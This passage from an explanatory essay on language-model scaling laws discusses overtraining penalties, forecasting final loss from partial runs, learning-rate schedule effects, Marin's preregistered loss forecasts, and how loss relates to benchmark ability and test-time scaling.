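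A higher exponent a increases the penalty for overtraining because a appears in both terms. When it is higher, shrinking the model raises the loss more and the benefit of extra tokens runs out sooner. At 100 times the optimal ratio, the penalty is 5.4, but it would be 3.5 if a were 0.1 lower and 7.8 if a were 0.1 higher. Choosing a slightly different floor for a constant-rate curve can easily change its fitted exponent by 0.1.

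For Llama 3 8B, with 1,875 tokens per parameter and an assumed optimum of 20, the penalty is 5.2. The run took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, so it was equivalent to a compute-optimal run of about 1.4 × 10^23. The other two exponents give values from 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^23. If the optimum for Meta's text and architecture was 40 tokens per parameter, the penalty falls to 3.3 even with the same *a*. Ranking heavily overtrained models by this kind of "effective compute" is therefore likely to involve errors of a factor of two, which is larger than many of the differences between rival models.

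The coupled law leads to the same formula. Its outer exponent k raises the increase in loss to the power k, but it also makes the loss fall more slowly with compute, and the two effects cancel. However, the inner exponents differ from those in an additive fit. With the values Videau and colleagues published for their second grid (0.73 for size and 0.63 for data), a version of the formula for unequal exponents gives a penalty between 5 and 6 at 30 times the optimal ratio, about twice the additive estimate. The share of compute lost to overtraining by that much is therefore 60 percent if the additive law is right and more than 80 percent if the coupled law is right.

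Estimating the optimal model size introduces another error. A common method is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size, and take the lowest point. When α and β are equal, the true curve is a symmetric cosh, which a parabola fits well near the minimum. When they differ, one side of the curve is steeper. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method is then biased even on noise-free synthetic data. For the published Llama 3 experiments, the bias makes the recommended model too small, which wastes 6.5 percent of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. The paper estimates the cost of the wasted compute at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

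By the formula above with a = 0.35, a loss of 6.5 percent corresponds to a ratio that is wrong by a factor of a little over two. This error matters little to a developer but more to a forecaster who uses the same ratio as the baseline for x, because the penalty is nearly flat around the optimum but steep for models that are already far from it.

### Predicting the end of a run from its first third

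In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) ran the broadest test of how well partial training curves predict later losses. They collected 1.9 million loss measurements from 485 published models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo and the overtrained models of Gadre and colleagues, and fitted over 1,000 additive laws. In the main tests, they fitted a law to every model in a family except the largest, then compared the law's predictions with the largest model's losses over roughly the last 70 percent of training.

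They found that predictions were considerably better when they used losses from throughout training instead of only the final ones, as long as they left out the very beginning. For some model families, such as OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15 percent with all the losses and fell to between 4 and 10 percent without those from the first 10 billion tokens.

A forecaster can also fit the law to the early part of the target model's own run, as in the constant-rate substitute. Choshen and colleagues report that the final loss can generally be estimated about a third of the way through training. They recommend this over building a law from smaller models when the compute budget allows.

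This is weaker support for reading data scaling from one curve than it may seem, because the final loss is easy to predict. Going from a third of a run to the end only triples the number of tokens. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, falls by just 0.016 nats, or 0.8 percent, after the first 5 trillion. A forecast of no further improvement would therefore be within 1 percent. If the learning rate were still at its peak after 5 trillion tokens and the final decay lowered the loss by another 0.05 nats, the same forecast would be off by about 3 percent.

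That is still within the accuracy that Choshen and colleagues consider realistic. Their best forecasts were typically off by 4 percent, and they note that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5 percent. With an error of 4 percent, researchers can still distinguish many architectures and datasets. But Choshen and colleagues point out that doubling the training data of a 400-million-parameter model from Gadre and colleagues lowered its loss by only roughly 4 percent. Doubling the data lowers the loss less for a larger or more heavily trained model, so a 4 percent error would hide the improvement.

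Errors also varied a lot between model families. Using size coefficients borrowed from another family and checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model gave a prediction of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's loss with an error below 1 percent. The same approach failed for OPT, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37 percent when made from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15 percent when made from a 30-billion-parameter one.

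Choshen and colleagues also found that, across families, three combinations of the five fitted coefficients accounted for 99.49 percent of the variation, and that β rose and fell with the logarithm of B. They suggest that scaling laws may have fewer free constants than people assume. Some of that regularity could come from the fitting, since a change in β can offset a change in B, as the Chinchilla refit showed. It would then be a sign of how poorly the runs determine β.

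All of these fits assume that the learning-rate schedule has a negligible effect, which Choshen and colleagues state and suggest revisiting. Many of the models, including Pythia, had a learning rate that fell throughout most of training, so their early loss curves already included part of the gain from decay. With WSD, nearly all of that gain comes at the end of training. The finding about the first third of training may therefore not apply to a constant-rate curve unless the forecaster corrects for decay.

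*Universal scaling law* (2026) attempts to remove this limitation with a law that predicts the loss at any point in a run, at any scale. The law combines ordinary scaling laws for final losses with convex optimization theory and a transformation that makes the curves of different runs coincide. The paper reports that the approach works across several architectures, optimizers and kinds of data. If so, a forecaster with enough reference runs could match a new curve against them instead of fitting it in isolation, but an outsider with only one published plot would not have those runs.

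### Did undecayed losses distort the first data law?

The learning rate schedule may have affected an estimate of data scaling as early as the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. The best-known criticism of that study concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes this allocation as the core purpose of scaling laws. A less familiar argument, made in an online discussion after the Chinchilla paper appeared, concerns the value of data itself.

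Kaplan and colleagues estimated their 2020 data law by training on datasets of different sizes and stopping each run when the test loss no longer improved. Runs on small datasets stopped sooner, so under a schedule of fixed length they ended at a higher learning rate. The losses from these runs would be too high, like other mid-run losses, and would make the fitted curve too steep. If so, loss improves more slowly with data than the law implied.

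The argument doesn't conflict with Chinchilla's advice to train on more data, because that advice depends on how much data helps relative to model size.

An invented example shows roughly how large the error is likely to be. Suppose the measured losses are 4.00 nats on a small dataset and 3.20 on one ten times as large. A power law without a floor, the form used in 2020, then has an exponent of 0.097. If a full decay would have lowered the first loss by 0.05 and the second by only 0.01, the corrected exponent is 0.093. The measured slope is too steep by about 5 percent, which hardly matters. The error would be larger over a range where adding data lowers the loss less, because the missing gain from decay would be a bigger share of the fall in loss.

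Lowering the learning rate may also not give the usual gain on small datasets. Those runs stopped because the models had begun to overfit after many passes over the same text. Lowering the rate at that point would reduce noise, but it could also help the model fit its training examples more closely. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a schedule matched to each dataset, so the direction of the effect is plausible but its size is untested.

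The same correction does not apply to a modern constant-rate curve. The problem in the 2020 experiments, if there was one, came from comparing losses at different learning rates, which does not happen along a constant-rate curve. The more likely error in such a curve has the opposite sign.

### Losses that Marin announced in advance

In most tests of scaling laws, researchers already have the losses they are trying to predict, and they can choose among many equations and fitting methods that give different answers. Marin, the open project behind the 8B and 32B runs used as examples earlier, now publishes a forecast before each large run and lets anyone follow the training live.

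Its first such test was Delphi, a family of dense models. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the smaller models, describes the method. The team wrote a recipe that turns any compute budget into a full set of training settings, trained small models of several sizes at each budget in a series starting at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, and fitted a scaling law to the results. The law predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens to within 0.2 percent. That run took 10^23 FLOPs, 300 times the compute used for the forecast.

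The second forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. Marin launched the run in spring 2026, and it finished in May with a lower loss than predicted. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1 percent of the forecast. Together, these imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

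*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports the same accuracy for Snowball, a smaller model that Marin trained for much longer. The table lists these runs and the largest one, which finished pretraining on November 5, 2026.

| Run | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Loss compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi 25B | 25 billion | 0.6 trillion | 24 | within 0.2 percent |
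| 129B mixture of experts | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 63 | within 1 percent |
| Snowball 67B | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 | within 1 percent |
| 535B mixture of experts | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 | on course in September 2026 |

These forecasts are accurate, but their errors are larger as a share of the reducible loss than of the total loss. One percent of a loss of 2.252 is 0.023 nats. If the irreducible loss were 1.82, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, this would be about 5 percent of the reducible loss, and a developer would need roughly a third more compute to make up the difference. An error of 0.2 percent would correspond to about 6 percent more compute. A forecast accurate to 1 percent is good enough to show that a run is healthy, and one accurate to 0.2 percent is good enough to choose between training recipes.

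Neither result tests the constant-rate substitute, because Marin's forecasts don't rely on it. The Delphi models used WSD with a linear decay to zero over the last 20 percent of training, so the law describes losses after decay. The two mixture-of-experts runs used a linear decay with no long constant phase. Marin's Delphi recipe also scales the learning rate with the number of training tokens to the power −0.3, which halves the rate when the tokens increase tenfold. Its forecasts therefore describe runs tuned for their planned length, which a constant-rate curve does not.

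Delphi is also weak evidence about overtraining, because the recipe aims for compute-optimal models. Snowball, which *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) calls the project's first overtrained mixture of experts, is more relevant. A forecast within 1 percent at 5,000 tokens per active parameter is a real achievement, but Dial notes that Snowball's data mixture changed and its context window grew during the run. The final error alone can't show whether the forecast estimated the value of data correctly or whether several errors offset one another.

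Long runs can also fail in ways that short ones don't reveal. When Marin left out a small penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing, the loss rose sharply in overtrained runs. The normalization gain feeding the output layer had kept growing during training. A curve fitted before the loss rose would not have predicted the failure.

Marin used runs 300 times smaller to predict the 535-billion-parameter model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. Hall wrote in early September that training was matching the predictions. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, describes the forecast as a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. The team did update the data mixture along the way. Since those improvements could explain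 a result better than the forecast, only a worse result would count clearly against the scaling law.

### From loss to ability

Forecasters rarely care about loss itself, so Marin uses two regressions to predict benchmark scores. The first predicts a smooth quantity, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question. The second, fitted to a large set of outside models, converts that probability into a benchmark score along an S-shaped curve. Both are needed because models below about 10^21 FLOPs score close to chance, even while the probabilities improve steadily.

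Models with the same pretraining loss can still perform differently after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo pretrained for different lengths of time. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to later changes as pretraining continues. A data slope measured in pretraining loss would have shown only an improvement and missed this decline.

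However, the way people use a model can favor training a smaller one on more data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks where a model can make several attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the same compute budget allows more attempts. If a large model solves a problem 30 percent of the time and a model a tenth of its size solves it 10 percent of the time, ten attempts by the small model succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent.

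That calculation is too generous if problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the small model's 10 percent is an average over one problem that it solves 20 percent of the time and another that it never solves. Ten attempts then succeed on 89 percent of trials for the first problem and none for the second, an average of 45 percent. Roberts and colleagues allow for this in one of their two models by fitting a whole distribution of difficulties. The other adds a term to the additive law for the number of attempts m:

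L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/m^γ

Here L is the loss on the task, and G and γ are fitted constants. This γ is unrelated to the γ of a constant-rate curve. If the budget is F FLOPs per output token, then m = F/(2N), and the last term becomes G·(2N/F)^γ. This term shrinks as the model gets smaller, which moves the optimum toward small models trained on a lot of data.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters, many of them from Porian and colleagues, and evaluated them on eight simple tasks. The output budget was 140 billion FLOPs per token, enough for one attempt by Chinchilla or 70 by a model with 1 billion parameters. Both versions recommended training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues then trained new models in the recommended range, and these did better than the compute-optimal models at the same output budget.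 The overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning, although they were harder to fine-tune, as in the OLMo result.

The recommendation assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among the attempts, which is realistic for a program with tests or a proof that a computer can check, but much less so for an essay or a medical judgment. The evidence also comes from models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, while the forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOPs. The new training runs support the direction of the recommendation, but how far a developer should go still depends on the slope of the loss at very high ratios, where the additive law behind both versions tends to be too optimistic.
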